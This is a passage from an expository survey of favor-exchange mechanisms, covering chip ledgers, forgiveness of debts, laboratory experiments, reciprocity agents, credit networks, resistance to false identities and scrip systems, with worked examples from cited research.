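A larger *n* is more efficient, but a smaller *n* limits players' exposure to loss and gives them more incentive to be honest. Kawahara proved how fast this trade-off eases as players become more patient. The number of chips they can sustain grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − δ), so when 1 − δ falls by a factor of ten, the number of chips roughly triples, as in the table. The loss compared with the efficient payoff shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ), and no equilibrium in which the players respond to the public record of favors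 can make it shrink faster.

### Debts that shrink

For players of a given patience, though, more flexible ledgers can do better. In *Trading Favors*, Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008) modified the chip rule so that the exchange rate between favors depended on each player's current entitlement, and entitlements could grow or shrink over time. Together these changes allowed considerably higher payoffs. In the best arrangements, the relative price of favors fell as a player's entitlement rose. The position of the player who was behind also improved during periods without trade, which they call forgiveness.

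Forgiving a debtor helps even though the debtor might be hiding chances to repay. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, explain this through the creditor's incentives. Suppose Ben owes Ana a favor, and players can give any part of a dollar they receive. In the simplest kind of favor exchange, Ana gives nothing until Ben has repaid her, so the pair loses the benefit of her giving any dollar she receives in the meantime. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell instead let the debt shrink after each round in which neither player gives. If Ben receives a dollar in the next round, he has to give all of it. After one round without giving, he can settle the debt with less than a dollar, and after two, with even less.

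Now Ana has a reason to give something even while Ben owes her. If she hides a dollar, the round passes without a favor and her claim on him shrinks. The total that the two players are prepared to give stays constant over time, so Ana's contribution rises as Ben's obligation falls. Ben does better by repaying than by hiding his own dollars until little of the debt is left, because repaying puts him ahead and the terms ensure that this is worth more to him. The pair earns strictly more than it would by waiting for each favor to be returned.

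The drawback of forgiveness is that the agent's loss no longer has a fixed limit. If Ben hides every dollar he receives, Ana sees only a long series of quiet rounds, so his debt keeps shrinking and she keeps giving him part of her dollars. Under the chip rule, she would have stopped after *n* favors. Forgiveness therefore suits partners who can count on each other to follow their incentives, but it protects poorly against a partner who takes whatever is available.

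Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell also consider pairs that keep no record of who owes whom. If a round passes without a gift, both players are worse off, for example because they may stop cooperating. This can work better than a ledger when quiet rounds are rare, since a missing gift then usually means that someone is hiding a dollar, and honest players seldom suffer the penalty. But if quiet rounds are common and gifts often fail to benefit the receiver, such a pair can't cooperate at all.

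The two methods can also work together. In the first round nobody owes anything, so both players can agree to give everything they receive. If one gives, they begin trading favors, with the giver owed a favor. If neither gives, both suffer the penalty. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell call this first round a honeymoon and find that it raises the total payoff under a wide range of conditions.

Smaller favors can help when players dislike risk. *Favor-trading with Concave Utility Functions* (Kalla, 2010) considers a player with a windfall who can share it with one who has nothing, when each additional bit of money matters less than the last. A small enough gift hurts the giver much less than it helps the receiver, so players can trade some favors however impatient they are. In one example, replacing one large favor with two smaller steps raised the pair's combined payoff by 1% to 4%, depending on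 whether one player started ahead.

### When one player needs more help

The chip rule works well only if both players need favors about equally often. Olszewski and Safronov illustrate the problem with two players and one apple per round. Say Ana values the apple more with probability θ, and Ben values it more otherwise. Whoever eats the apple gives the other a chip.

If θ is 0.6, Ana spends chips faster than she earns them and keeps running out. While she has none, Ben gets the apple even if she wants it more. Adding chips postpones the first shortage, but even with a very large number of chips, Ana has none in a share (2θ − 1)/(2θ) of all rounds, or one round in six. Differences in how much each player gains from an apple don't cause this problem.

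The solution is for Ana to hand over fewer chips per apple. If she gives a chip for only two of every three apples she receives, chosen at random, chips flow equally in both directions, and the pair can again come close to the efficient outcome. But Ana then eats three apples for every two that Ben eats. This imbalance in favors grows for as long as they know each other, even though the chip balance stays within its limit, so the limit no longer caps what Ben gives up. The share of apples for which Ana gives a chip also depends on θ, so she has a reason to exaggerate how often she will need the apple.

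Organizations can also make people swap places. *Management Rotation as a Mechanism to Support Favor Exchanges in Organizations* (Argyres and Zanarone, 2026) models two company divisions that sometimes need to borrow staff or equipment from each other. In the model, both managers see when a division needs a favor, so the only difficulty is that needs are unequal.

Suppose a manager loses 1 by giving a favor and gains 3 by receiving one, and that in each period Ana's division has a 50% chance of having to give a favor and a 25% chance of needing one. Cooperation then brings Ana an average of only 0.25 per period, while Ben gets 1.25, so she has little to lose by refusing. If the two managers regularly swap divisions, each can expect about 0.75 in the long run. Argyres and Zanarone find that rotation helps when managers are moderately patient. Very impatient managers won't cooperate even with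 rotation, and very patient ones will cooperate without it. The idea came partly from a manager at a Chinese builder of power stations, who said that people there change roles every two to three years.

### When favors come in more than two sizes

So far, each player has had only two possible situations, such as having or not having a dollar to give. In another of Olszewski and Safronov's examples, an apple can be worth 1, 2 or 3 to each player. The player who reports the higher value gets the apple and gives the other player a chip. If the reports are equal, they toss a coin for the apple and neither gives a chip.

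The problem arises when a player values the apple at 2. If a chip is worth less than 1 to her, she gains by reporting 3, because she wins more apples and gives up chips she doesn't much want. If a chip is worth more than 1, she gains by reporting 1 and collecting chips. She tells the truth only if a chip is worth exactly 1, but its value changes with the number of chips she holds. When the apple has only two possible values, both players tell the truth across a range of chip values.

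As a result, a one-for-one chip rule achieves nothing in this example, because the only equilibrium is to toss a coin for every apple. Setting different chip rates for different pairs of reports recovers part of the gain, but Olszewski and Safronov prove that no fixed set of rates gets arbitrarily close to full efficiency. They conjecture that rates which also depend on the current balance could do so, much as in Hauser and Hopenhayn's more flexible ledgers. The number of chips owed for a favor would then change every time someone did one, which would be demanding for two neighbors.

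### How people trade favors in the laboratory

Degan, Li and Xie (2024), in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, tested how people trade favors when neither can see what a favor costs the other. They recruited 194 people, mostly undergraduates, for 16 sessions at a laboratory in Canada. In each round, both members of a pair decided at the same time whether to do the other a favor. A favor was always worth 10 to the receiver. It had a 45% chance of costing the giver only 1. Otherwise, it cost 11 in half of the sessions and 15 in the other half. The two players never both had the low cost in the same round. After each round, the pair had an 85% chance of continuing. When a game ended, everyone got a new partner, and a session included about 12 games.

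A favor was worthwhile for the pair only when it cost 1. But a player with a low cost could always refuse and pretend it was high, so two players who did every low-cost favor would not be in equilibrium. A ledger with a limit of one or two favors could keep them honest. Each player does every low-cost favor until they are ahead by the limit, and then waits. Degan and colleagues point out that this rule is equivalent to the chip rule. With a limit of 2, a pair that followed it could expect about 3.5 points each per round, out of a possible 4.05.

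People did favors 53.8% of the time when the cost was low and 10.9% when it was high. Degan and colleagues report an average efficiency of 63%, on a scale where zero means doing only the high-cost favors. A pair that never helped would score about 12% when the high cost was 11 and about 40% when it was 15. Compared with never helping, the players captured roughly half of the available gain, well below what they would have captured by using the ledger.

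The researchers then estimated which strategies best explained the last five games of each session. Three accounted for nearly all the behavior.

| Strategy | Estimated share across the four versions of the experiment |
|---|---|
| Never do a favor | 19–52% |
| Do every cheap favor, without keeping count | 15–42% |
| Do cheap favors up to a limit of one or two | 12–39% |

So a substantial minority behaved as if they kept a ledger. The true share may be higher, because a player with a generous limit who never reaches it looks just like one who isn't counting. The games also averaged only six to seven rounds, and many players' choices fitted several strategies equally well. But a separate test also suggests that some people kept count. People who had given more favors than they had received were about 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to do a cheap favor.

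In half of the sessions, the screen also showed each player's net number of favors in large colored type. Players could have worked this out from the history they already saw, but displaying it raised the estimated share of ledger-keepers by 11 to 12 percentage points. The display improved efficiency only in sessions where the high cost was 11. In those sessions, the share of players who never did a favor was also lower with the display (19%) than without it (52%).

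The ordinary ledger lets the player who is ahead stop giving. A stricter one, which almost no one used, requires the player who has fallen behind by the limit to do a favor in the next round, whatever it costs. When the high cost was 11, the stricter ledger was also an equilibrium, and it yielded 3.9 points per round instead of 2.9 with a limit of 1, and 4.0 instead of 3.5 with a limit of 2. It yielded more because an expensive favor wasted only one point, while withholding a cheap one wasted nine. Degan and colleagues suggest that people find it more acceptable to excuse someone from giving than to make someone repay when it is painful.

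## Deciding what a favor is worth

A chip shows that someone did a favor but not how large it was. Suppose Ana helps Ben three times, and each time she gives up 1 point and he gains 5. Ben helps Ana once, giving up 4 points while she gains 6. Ben owes Ana if they count favors or points gained, but Ana owes Ben if they count points given up.

| Unit | Ana gave | Ben gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
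| Number of favors | 3 | 1 | Ben owes 2 |
| Cost to the giver | 3 | 4 | Ana owes 1 |
| Benefit to the receiver | 15 | 6 | Ben owes 9 |

None of these figures measures how much better off each neighbor is. Ana has gained 6 − 3 = 3 and Ben has gained 15 − 4 = 11, so Ben is 8 ahead. That gap is Ana's benefit balance plus her cost balance, 9 + (−1), so a ledger meant to equalize gains would have to track both.

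The choice of unit also affects what a limit guarantees. Ana's loss is what her favors cost her minus what Ben's were worth to her. Suppose every favor is worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. Ben's favors are then worth at least as much to Ana as they cost him, so her loss can't exceed her cost balance. Her favors cost her no more than they are worth to him, so her loss can't exceed her benefit balance either. A limit of *L* in either unit therefore caps her loss at *L*, provided both people report their figures honestly. A limit on the number of favors doesn't cap her loss this way when favors differ in size.

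### Sen's reciprocity agents

In *Reciprocity*, Sen (1996) gives the example of a person who spends five minutes picking up someone's photographs from a shop, then asks them for a two-hour drive to the airport. Under tit-for-tat, which ignores the size of a favor, the second person should agree.

Sen's agents weigh the size of the request against the history of the relationship. An agent helps with probability

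1/(1 + exp[(*C* − β × *C*avg − *B*)/τ]).

*C* is the extra cost of this request to the helper, and *C*avg is the average cost of the helper's tasks, so a helper used to large tasks is more willing to accept a large request. *B* is the total cost the asker has saved the helper, minus the total cost the helper has taken on for the asker. The constant β sets how generous the helper is to strangers. When *B* is zero, the helper accepts half the time if the request costs β times its average task. The constant τ sets how gradually the chance of helping falls as the cost rises. If τ is very small, the helper accepts almost every request below a certain cost and refuses almost every request above it.

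Unlike the balances above, *B* is the helper's own profit from the relationship. Both partners can have a positive *B* at once. In the opening example, Ana's is 3 and Ben's is 11, so both are inclined to continue.

The table gives the chance of help for one of Sen's sample settings, where β × *C*avg is 2 and τ is 0.75.

| Cost of the request | Helper has lost 3 so far | No history | Helper has gained 3 so far |
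|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 79% | over 99% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6% | 79% |

This rule has no fixed limit, but the chance of help falls quickly as losses grow. With these settings, a partner who never helps and keeps asking for favors that cost 1 has to ask about eight times on average to get three favors, 79 times to get five and over 1,000 times to get seven.

### Delivering packages among selfish agents

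Sen tested the rule in a simulated delivery service. Agents carried packages from a central depot to addresses up to three units away along one of four roads. Delivering a package alone cost twice the distance, but an agent already going at least that far could take a second package for half as much.

Agents that always helped each other did about a third less work than agents that worked alone, and groups of Sen's reciprocators did almost as well. The workload of tit-for-tat agents was less than 5% below the reciprocators', because they kept helping partners who had already taken much more than they gave. But tit-for-tat agents shared the work much less evenly, so some worked hard while others benefited.

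Sen then made 25 of the 100 agents selfish, so they asked for help but never gave it. The selfish agents did better than the reciprocators when everyone had few packages to deliver, because there were still plenty of partners they had not yet exploited. With many packages, the reciprocators did better, because they could keep trading favors with each other after they had stopped helping the selfish agents.

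How well reciprocators did depended heavily on β, their generosity to strangers. In *Believing others*, Sen (2002) gave each of 100 agents 500 packages and varied the share of selfish agents. With β at 0.5, reciprocators did better than selfish agents until about 80% of the group was selfish. At 90%, they did more work than if they had ignored everyone else. With β at 2, selfish agents did better than reciprocators in every mixture. But when only 10% of agents were selfish, both types did better with β at 2 than at 0.5, because the reciprocators formed more partnerships. Raising β therefore works much like raising a ledger's limit.

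Sen tried to keep the generous setting safe by having agents pool their experience. Before helping, an agent added up the balances that all the other agents reported having with the asker. This sharply reduced what selfish agents could take, as long as the selfish agents reported truthfully. When they lied by praising each other and disparaging helpful agents, they overwhelmed the reciprocators once selfish agents made up more than 20% of the group. The reciprocators then did about 75% more work than they would have done alone.

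The remedy was for reciprocators to believe only agents they had already benefited from. When liars made up half the group, reciprocators then averaged about 1,630 units of work and liars about 1,940, compared with about 2,000 for an agent working alone. The remedy assumes that helpful agents are also honest. Sen points out that a helpful agent might lie too, for example by disparaging a good partner so that the partner has more time to help the liar.

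### Estimating a partner's patience

Sen's agents judge a partner by what they have gained so far. An agent can also try to estimate how much the partner cares about the future, and Christopher Hazard based an adaptive form of tit-for-tat on such estimates. He designed it for favors whose burdens and benefits vary at random and differ between partners. He published it in 2008 in the AAAI workshop collection *Coordination, Organization, Institutions and Norms in Agent Systems*.

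Each agent has a private discount factor, γ, which measures its patience as δ did in the chip model. Hazard's agents treat a high γ as a sign of trustworthiness, since patient agents have more reason to return favors, and they are cautious with partners they haven't met. Agents using this strategy reach an equilibrium in which they benefit from trading favors, even if some are more patient than others. They can also exchange reports about third parties and check earlier reports for deception. The one form of communication that Hazard analyzed in detail made agents more protective of their own payoffs.

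*Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce*, a later paper by Hazard and Singh, shows how to estimate γ from behavior. The same method works for favors. Say Ben gains 1 in every future period if he stays on good terms with Ana, and nothing if he refuses her now. Those future gains are worth γ/(1 − γ) to him today, so he will give up 3 to do her a favor only if γ is at least 3/4. Before they meet, Ana treats every value of γ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so her estimate is the average, 1/2. If he does the favor, she knows that γ is between 3/4 and 1, and her estimate rises to 7/8. If he refuses, it falls to 3/8. Where cheats often return under new names, Hazard and Singh suggest starting with a lower estimate, although it then takes longer to recognize a good newcomer.

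Small favors reveal little about γ. If Ben gives up 0.1 to do Ana a favor, she learns only that γ is at least 1/11, and she learns nothing more from a hundred such favors. Hazard and Singh make the same point about a shop that has always sold good, cheap office supplies. A buyer can't conclude that the shop will also supply a good office chair, because it may gain far more by cheating on an expensive item.

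However, Ana has to know how much Ben gives up to do a favor. If he gives up 0.5 but convinces her that he gave up 3, she will conclude that his γ is at least 3/4 when he has shown only that it is at least 1/3. Hazard and Singh assume that agents can compare each other's gains and losses. They also note that a patient agent may still steal if it doesn't expect to be caught.

Ben may also help because he cares about Ana. *The evolution of reciprocity based on welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Wang and Powell, 2023) describes this with a ratio, λ, the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff relative to their own. It is much like the Bayesian Reciprocator's *p*. In the opening example, Ben's favor cost him 4 and was worth 6 to Ana, so unless he hoped for repayment, his λ is at least 2/3. Ana's favors each cost her 1 and were worth 5 to Ben, which shows only that her λ is at least 1/5. Counted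 by benefit, Ben owes Ana 9, yet his one favor is better evidence of goodwill than any of hers. Qi and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to judge generosity because they don't know exactly what it costs others to help them.

*Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents* describes a strategy that uses such a weight. An agent gives its partner's payoff a weight 0.1 higher than the partner seems to give the agent's, up to a maximum of 1. If the partner cares only about itself, the weight stays at 0.1, so the agent does a favor only when the partner gains more than ten times what the agent gives up. Two agents using this strategy raise their weights in turn until both do every favor that helps the recipient more than it hurts the giver.

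### Three ways to manipulate the ledger

Ben can try to gain by overstating the effort his favors take, by doing easy favors that Ana never asked for, or by repaying large favors with small ones. The table shows how each method affects a ledger that starts at zero.

| What Ben does | By number | By cost | By benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a favor that costs 4 and is worth 6, but says it cost 8 | Ana owes 1 | Ana owes 8 instead of 4 | Ana owes 6 |
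| Does five small jobs unasked, each costing 0.2 and worth 0.5 | Ana owes 5 | Ana owes 1 | Ana owes 2.5 |
| Repays a favor that cost Ana 4 and was worth 8 to him with one that costs 1 and is worth 2 to her | They are even | Ben owes 3 | Ben owes 6 |

Ben can inflate Ana's debt by overstating the cost of helping her, but only if the ledger records costs. If it records benefits instead, Ana is tempted to say that his help was hardly any use. Counting favors avoids both problems because nobody has to report a value. This is why the ledger that Degan and colleagues studied can work even though neither player sees the other's costs.

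Whatever the unit, though, Ben can exaggerate a favor's cost to excuse a refusal. In *A model of informal favor exchange on networks*, Choi, Moore and Oak (2018) consider a community where members must do any favor that costs less than a set threshold. The others exclude anyone who refuses such a favor or won't join in the punishment. Choi and colleagues prove that some threshold always makes this arrangement stable and leaves every participant better off on average. But if only the giver knows the cost, a member can refuse every favor by claiming that it costs just over the threshold.

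Unrequested favors do the most damage when Ana counts the number of favors rather than adding up their value. After doing five small jobs worth 2.5 in total, Ben could ask for five favors that cost her 4 each, or 20 altogether. Charities try something similar when they send a small gift with an appeal for money, though many people keep the gift and give nothing.

If the ledger records the time Ben spends, Ana owes little for quick jobs, but she also owes him for work she didn't want. If he spends four hours trimming a hedge that she liked tall, she owes him four hours. If the ledger records benefit instead, she owes nothing, but Ben has to take her word that the trimming didn't benefit her.

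Sen's delivery agents avoid this problem because they help only when asked, and an agent asks only if the help would save it more effort than the helper would need. A ledger in any unit could apply the first rule by recording only favors that the receiver requested. The second rule prevents another abuse that Sen describes, in which an agent that is owed a favor may hand over a job that it could do with less effort itself, because the other agent has to do the work.

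Counting favors does not protect Ana when Ben repays large favors with small ones. In the table's third example, each exchange costs her 4 and brings her 2, yet the count returns to zero. After 50 exchanges she has lost 100, and no limit on the count would have stopped her. With a limit of 10, a ledger of costs would have stopped her after three exchanges and a ledger of benefits after one.

Ana's own profit, Sen's *B*, falls by 2 with each exchange. She can calculate it from her own costs and savings, so Ben can't distort it by lying about his. A firm lower limit on *B* would cap her loss even if some favors were wasteful, but it wouldn't give her a fair share of the gains. Ben could take favors that cost her 4, return favors worth just over 4 to her, and keep nearly all the gain.

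### Partners who can give little

Sen expects these results to hold when agents have roughly equal chances to help each other. Suppose instead that Ben needs three favors a month and can return only one, and that each favor leaves the giver worse off by 1 and the recipient better off by 3.

| Favors Ana does each month | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |

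Once Ben reaches the limit, he gets only one favor a month under a ledger that requires equal returns. The unit doesn't matter here, because all the favors are the same size. Yet Ana could do a second favor each month and still be better off than if they had never traded. Counting only her own profit, she could do all three without losing anything.

But Ana has less incentive to keep going than Ben. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) compares tit-for-tat with constant defection when costs and benefits differ from pair to pair. Its payoff formulas imply that, if everyone else reciprocates, an agent does at least as well by reciprocating as by defecting when the probability of another round is at least the total cost of the favors it gives divided by the total benefit of those it receives. If Ana does two favors a month, she needs a probability of at least 2/3, while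 Ben needs only 1/6. If she does three, she needs a probability of 1.

Saha, Sen and Dutta (2003) designed agents that compare what they lose by helping now with what they expect the same partner to save them later. They tested this rule on agents with different expertise and found that it adapted well when expertise or the mix of tasks changed. A specialist whose skills nobody has needed yet can get help because those skills may be useful later. But the rule gives no reason to help someone who will never be able to offer much.

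A ledger of completed favors doesn't distinguish a willing partner who fails from one who never tries. An agent could at least separate partners who can't help from those who won't by estimating competence and commitment separately. *Learning to trust in the competence and commitment of agents* does this, treating competence as the probability that a partner succeeds at a task and commitment as the partner's discount factor.

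Recording how much time or effort a favor takes can help people who are less able but can still contribute. If Ben needs three hours for a job that Ana finishes in one, a ledger of hours, like those that time banks keep, gives him three times as much credit as it would give her. It also gives him a reason to work slowly. Whichever unit the ledger uses, a neighbor who can return nothing gets help only up to the limit and then has to rely on people who help without expecting a return.

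## Many partners: passing claims through a network, and false identities

Suppose Ana can help only Ben, Ben can help only Cleo, and Cleo can help only Ana. If each pair keeps its own ledger with a limit of 3, Ana stops after three favors for Ben because he can't return them. Ben likewise stops after three favors for Cleo, and Cleo after three for Ana. Each has then given and received three favors, but every ledger has reached its limit, and higher limits would only delay this.

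The debts form a circle, so if the three people could pass claims to one another, they could cancel all their debts and start again.

A credit network makes this possible in larger groups. Each member sets a limit on how many favors each person they trust may owe them, and members exchange favors with strangers by passing debts along a chain of people who trust each other. *Strategic Formation of Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2015) reports that four groups of researchers independently invented the model while working on online reputation, auctions, informal borrowing and email spam.

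### Paying a stranger through a friend

Say Ana lets Ben owe her up to five favors, and Ben lets Cleo owe him up to three. Cleo wants two favors from Ana, who doesn't know her. Cleo gives Ben an IOU for two favors, Ben gives Ana his own IOU for two, and Ana helps Cleo. The table follows the updating rule in *Liquidity in Credit Networks* by Dandekar, Goel and colleagues (2010).

| Credit available | Before | After |
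|---|---|---|
| Favors Ben can get from Ana | 5 | 3 |
| Favors Ana can get from Ben | 0 | 2 |
| Favors Cleo can get from Ben | 3 | 1 |
| Favors Ben can get from Cleo | 0 | 2 |

Ana's balance is now +2 and Cleo's is −2. Ben's is zero, since Cleo owes him two favors and he owes Ana two. The total credit in the network is still eight, because each favor of credit used in one direction becomes available in the other.

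This chain could have carried at most three favors, the smaller of the two limits. Two people connected by several chains can split a payment across those chains. Dandekar and colleagues proved that the choice of route never affects which later payments can succeed. Any route lowers the payer's total credit, raises the receiver's by the same amount, and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Two routes can leave different debts between particular pairs, but a payment around a circle would turn one set of debts into the other.

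Ben gains nothing as the intermediary. He has taken on a debt to Ana in exchange for a claim on Cleo, and if Cleo never repays him, he loses two favors. He might reasonably want a fee, but Dandekar and colleagues note that fees would invalidate the result about routes.

### Why false accounts don't raise the loss

Suppose a cheat called Dan joins the network. Ana lets him owe her up to ten favors, Ben and Cleo allow up to five each, and no other honest member gives him any credit. Dan then creates 1,000 false accounts, which all give each other unlimited credit.

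To find the most he can take, consider the net debt that all of Dan's accounts together owe to honest members, starting from zero. It rises by one whenever an honest member does a favor for one of his accounts, and falls by one whenever one of his accounts does a favor for an honest member. Favors between two honest members leave it unchanged, and so do favors between two of Dan's accounts, even when the payment passes through the other side on its way. The net debt is therefore always equal to the favors Dan has taken minus those he has given. But no honest member *i* accepts more IOUs from account *j* than its limit, *c*ᵢⱼ, so

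favors taken − favors given ≤ the sum of *c*ᵢⱼ over all honest members *i* and all of Dan's accounts *j*.

Here the sum is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. The false accounts add nothing to it, because no honest member trusts them. Dan can use them to ask for favors, but each favor has to go through Ana, Ben or Cleo, who counts it against him.

If a scheme instead gives every new account a limit of *L*, *k* false accounts can take *kL* favors. With a limit of 3, Dan's 1,000 accounts could take 3,000 favors. They could take the same number from Ana if she kept only a private ledger.

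The cap of 20 depends on whom people choose to trust. If one of the false accounts talks Ana into another ten favors of credit, the cap rises to 30, but only Ana bears the extra risk. In the lecture *Credit Networks*, Goel (2022) explains that members are vulnerable only to people they trust directly, and only up to the amount of that trust. If a stranger helps Dan and Ben passes on the payment, Ben still owes the stranger after Dan disappears. Members therefore have more reason to choose carefully whom they trust than if the whole group backed everyone's debts.

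But the loss stays with Ben only if he does the five favors for the stranger. If he can't, or decides to leave as well, he becomes part of the defaulting group, and the loss passes to the people who trusted him, again up to their limits.

A widely trusted member can also default on far more than any one person would have allowed. If 20 people each trust someone for five favors, that person can default on 100. Ramseyer, Goel and Mazières (2020), in *Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents*, therefore add a cap on the total that any member can owe. A cap of ten on Dan would halve the possible loss in the example. The network can also cap what a group of accounts owes together, which helps when one person may control several of them. Both caps require someone to track total debts, whereas in an ordinary credit network each pair needs to know only the debts between them.

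### How often payments succeed

Credit runs out on a link when one side reaches its limit. Suppose Ana and Ben have *c* favors of credit between them, counting both directions, and each is equally likely to need the next favor. As under the chip rule, in the long run their balance is equally often at each possible value, so a request for a favor succeeds with probability *c*/(*c* + 1). Along a chain, every link must have credit left, so the probabilities multiply.

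| Total credit on each link | One link | Two links | Four links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| 20 | 95% | 91% | 82% |

These figures apply when only one chain connects the two people. A well-connected network has many chains, so one exhausted link matters less. In 2010, Dandekar and colleagues compared several networks with a central currency that gives every member the same total credit. With that currency, a payment fails only if the payer has nothing left. In the table, *n* is the number of members and *c* is the credit on each link.

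| Shape of the network | How often payments fail | With a central currency |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to one hub | in proportion to 1/*c* | in proportion to 1/*c* |
| A line or a ring | almost always, once the network is large | in proportion to 1/*c* |
| Everyone linked to everyone | in proportion to 1/(*nc*) | in proportion to 1/(*nc*) |
| Random links, *k* per member on average | in proportion to 1/(*kc*) (conjecture) | in proportion to 1/(*kc*) |

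Simulations support the conjecture about random links. In networks of 200 people with an average of 25 links each, more than 90% of payments succeeded even though each link had only one favor of credit. The formula for a central currency gives about 93%. With an average of ten links, 75% to 78% succeeded, compared with about 83% for a central currency. Networks of 20 people did about as well as networks of 500, so links per person matter much more than group size.

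These results assume that any two members are equally likely to pay each other, and that nobody changes a limit in response to what happens. If Ben needs more help than he can give, he will use up his credit no matter how many links he has.

Caps on total debt do little harm in a network where no part is poorly connected to the rest. Ramseyer and colleagues proved that if the caps are tight enough, the pattern of links has no effect and the network works like one with a single hub. If two members' balances can each range from −10 to +10, payments between them fail about 5% to 10% of the time.

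However, when there are caps, a new link can make payments between other people fail more often. In one of Ramseyer and colleagues' examples, four people trade through a hub that can't change its own total balance, and a payment between any two of them succeeds about 33% of the time. If two of them add a direct link with one favor of credit, the success rate for payments between the other two falls to 30%.

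### Which networks would selfish members form?

A member who extends credit takes a risk, but much of the benefit may go to others. Dandekar and colleagues (2015) studied which networks form when all members act in their own interest. If members fully trust only their friends and trade only with them, every equilibrium maximizes the group's total payoff, under mild assumptions about the size of payments.

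This no longer holds once payments can pass through other people. In one example, four people stand in a row, each trusts only the people next to them, and each can extend credit for only one favor. The two at the ends often want to trade with each other, while neighbors seldom trade. The group does best if one of the middle two extends credit to the other, which connects the ends. But that person would then complete only half of the trades with their outer neighbor, instead of two-thirds, and would gain nothing from the trades between the ends, so neither of the middle two extends the credit. The group's loss can be arbitrarily large compared with what it still earns.

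Dandekar and colleagues also considered members who all know each other's chances of defaulting and can each trust only one other person. If everyone picks the person least likely to default, they form a network with a single hub, which is the best possible arrangement. But if the hub defaults, almost everyone is hurt at once. A network with no credit can also be an equilibrium, because a single link is worth little when nobody else extends credit.

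In simulations where members knew more about people close to them, hubs appeared only when defaults were relatively rare. When defaults were more common, members mostly extended credit to those nearby. Some networks never formed because defaults were too common or trade was worth too little. When trade was valuable enough, self-interested members achieved most of the possible gains.

### Returning under a new name

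In a credit network, Dan gains nothing by coming back as a stranger, because all newcomers, including honest ones, start with no credit. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how much a group must lose by distrusting newcomers. They cite a woman who invented illnesses and abuse to win sympathy in online support groups. Whenever one group found her out, she joined another and started again.

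In their model, players meet a random partner each round for a donation game in which a favor takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 2. Everyone can see what each name has done. After every round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. This punishment no longer works when players can change names freely, because a player can refuse a favor and come back as a newcomer.

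One solution is for newcomers to help the established players they meet, who often don't help in return. Established players then keep their names, because a new name would make them newcomers again. The rule lowers the group's payoff by a fraction α/(2 − α) of the payoff from full cooperation, where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave each round, the loss is about 5%.

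Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers to keep them from refusing a favor and starting again under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to have newcomers do favors for established players, since the favor at least benefits someone. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better than this in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes. The group could instead distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody refused, but in a large group somebody refuses by mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would still be distrusted almost all the time.

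The group could also charge an entry fee. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor newcomers, and people who expect to stay only briefly have less reason to pay it. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community, so that people can stay anonymous but can't shed a bad record. An intermediary checks that an applicant hasn't had a pseudonym there before, then certifies the new one without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature appears on the letter. The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which one.

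### Tokens that anyone can spend

A group can also let people trade favors with strangers by issuing tokens, often called scrip. A member pays one token for a favor and earns one by doing a favor for anyone. If newcomers start with no tokens and nobody can borrow, false accounts can't get free help. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) points out that an agent's false identities must together do *d* units of work to earn *d* dollars. If new accounts started with tokens, a member could get free help by creating false ones.

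In *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) retell the story of a babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill in Washington whose members paid each other with coupons. At first there were too few coupons, so couples saved them by staying home, and then nobody could earn any. The co-op issued more, and babysitting picked up. Eventually it issued so many that most couples felt rich and no longer wanted to babysit.

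In Kash and colleagues' model, members work only when they hold fewer than a certain number of tokens. Adding tokens helps at first, because fewer people run out. But beyond a critical number of tokens per member, the only equilibrium of this kind is one where nobody works, so members can't spend the tokens they have already earned. A token scheme prevents people from taking favors on credit, but it doesn't guarantee that those who give first will get anything back.

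People who help for free bring a group closer to the point where no one else has a reason to help. In one example, each member can meet 1% of requests and needs one favor a day, and the giver of a favor loses a tenth of what the recipient gains. The group reaches that point when more than 1,145 people help for free, however large the group is.

Members can also use false accounts to get more work. If the group picks a volunteer at random for each job, a member with two accounts gets picked about twice as often. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) gives a formula for the share of a member's requests that succeed. A member who stops working once she has five tokens, and has as many chances to earn as to spend, can pay for 83% of the favors she needs. One false account raises this to 98%, and a second adds only about one percentage point. But if other people's false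 accounts halve her chances of earning, she can pay for only 49%. This gives her a reason to create some too, so false accounts tend to spread.

False accounts can also make the scheme collapse, because members who have them earn tokens more easily and so are content to hold fewer. In one calculation, the scheme worked with up to 10.25 tokens per member, but when a fifth of the members each added one false account, it had already collapsed at 9.5.

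Collusion is much less harmful here than among Sen's delivery agents, where liars praised each other to win trust. When a group pools its tokens, any member can pay as long as someone in the group has a token. Members therefore need to work less often, which usually leaves more paid work for everyone else. Most of the benefit comes from members effectively borrowing from each other, so Kash and colleagues suggest that the whole scheme might offer loans. It would then have to stop borrowers from escaping their debts under new names.

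### Repaying first and defaulting later

If limits are fixed, Dan can't increase what he takes by repaying for a while. But people usually trust a partner more after he repays them, and Dan can exploit this by returning small favors until Ana allows him a large debt.

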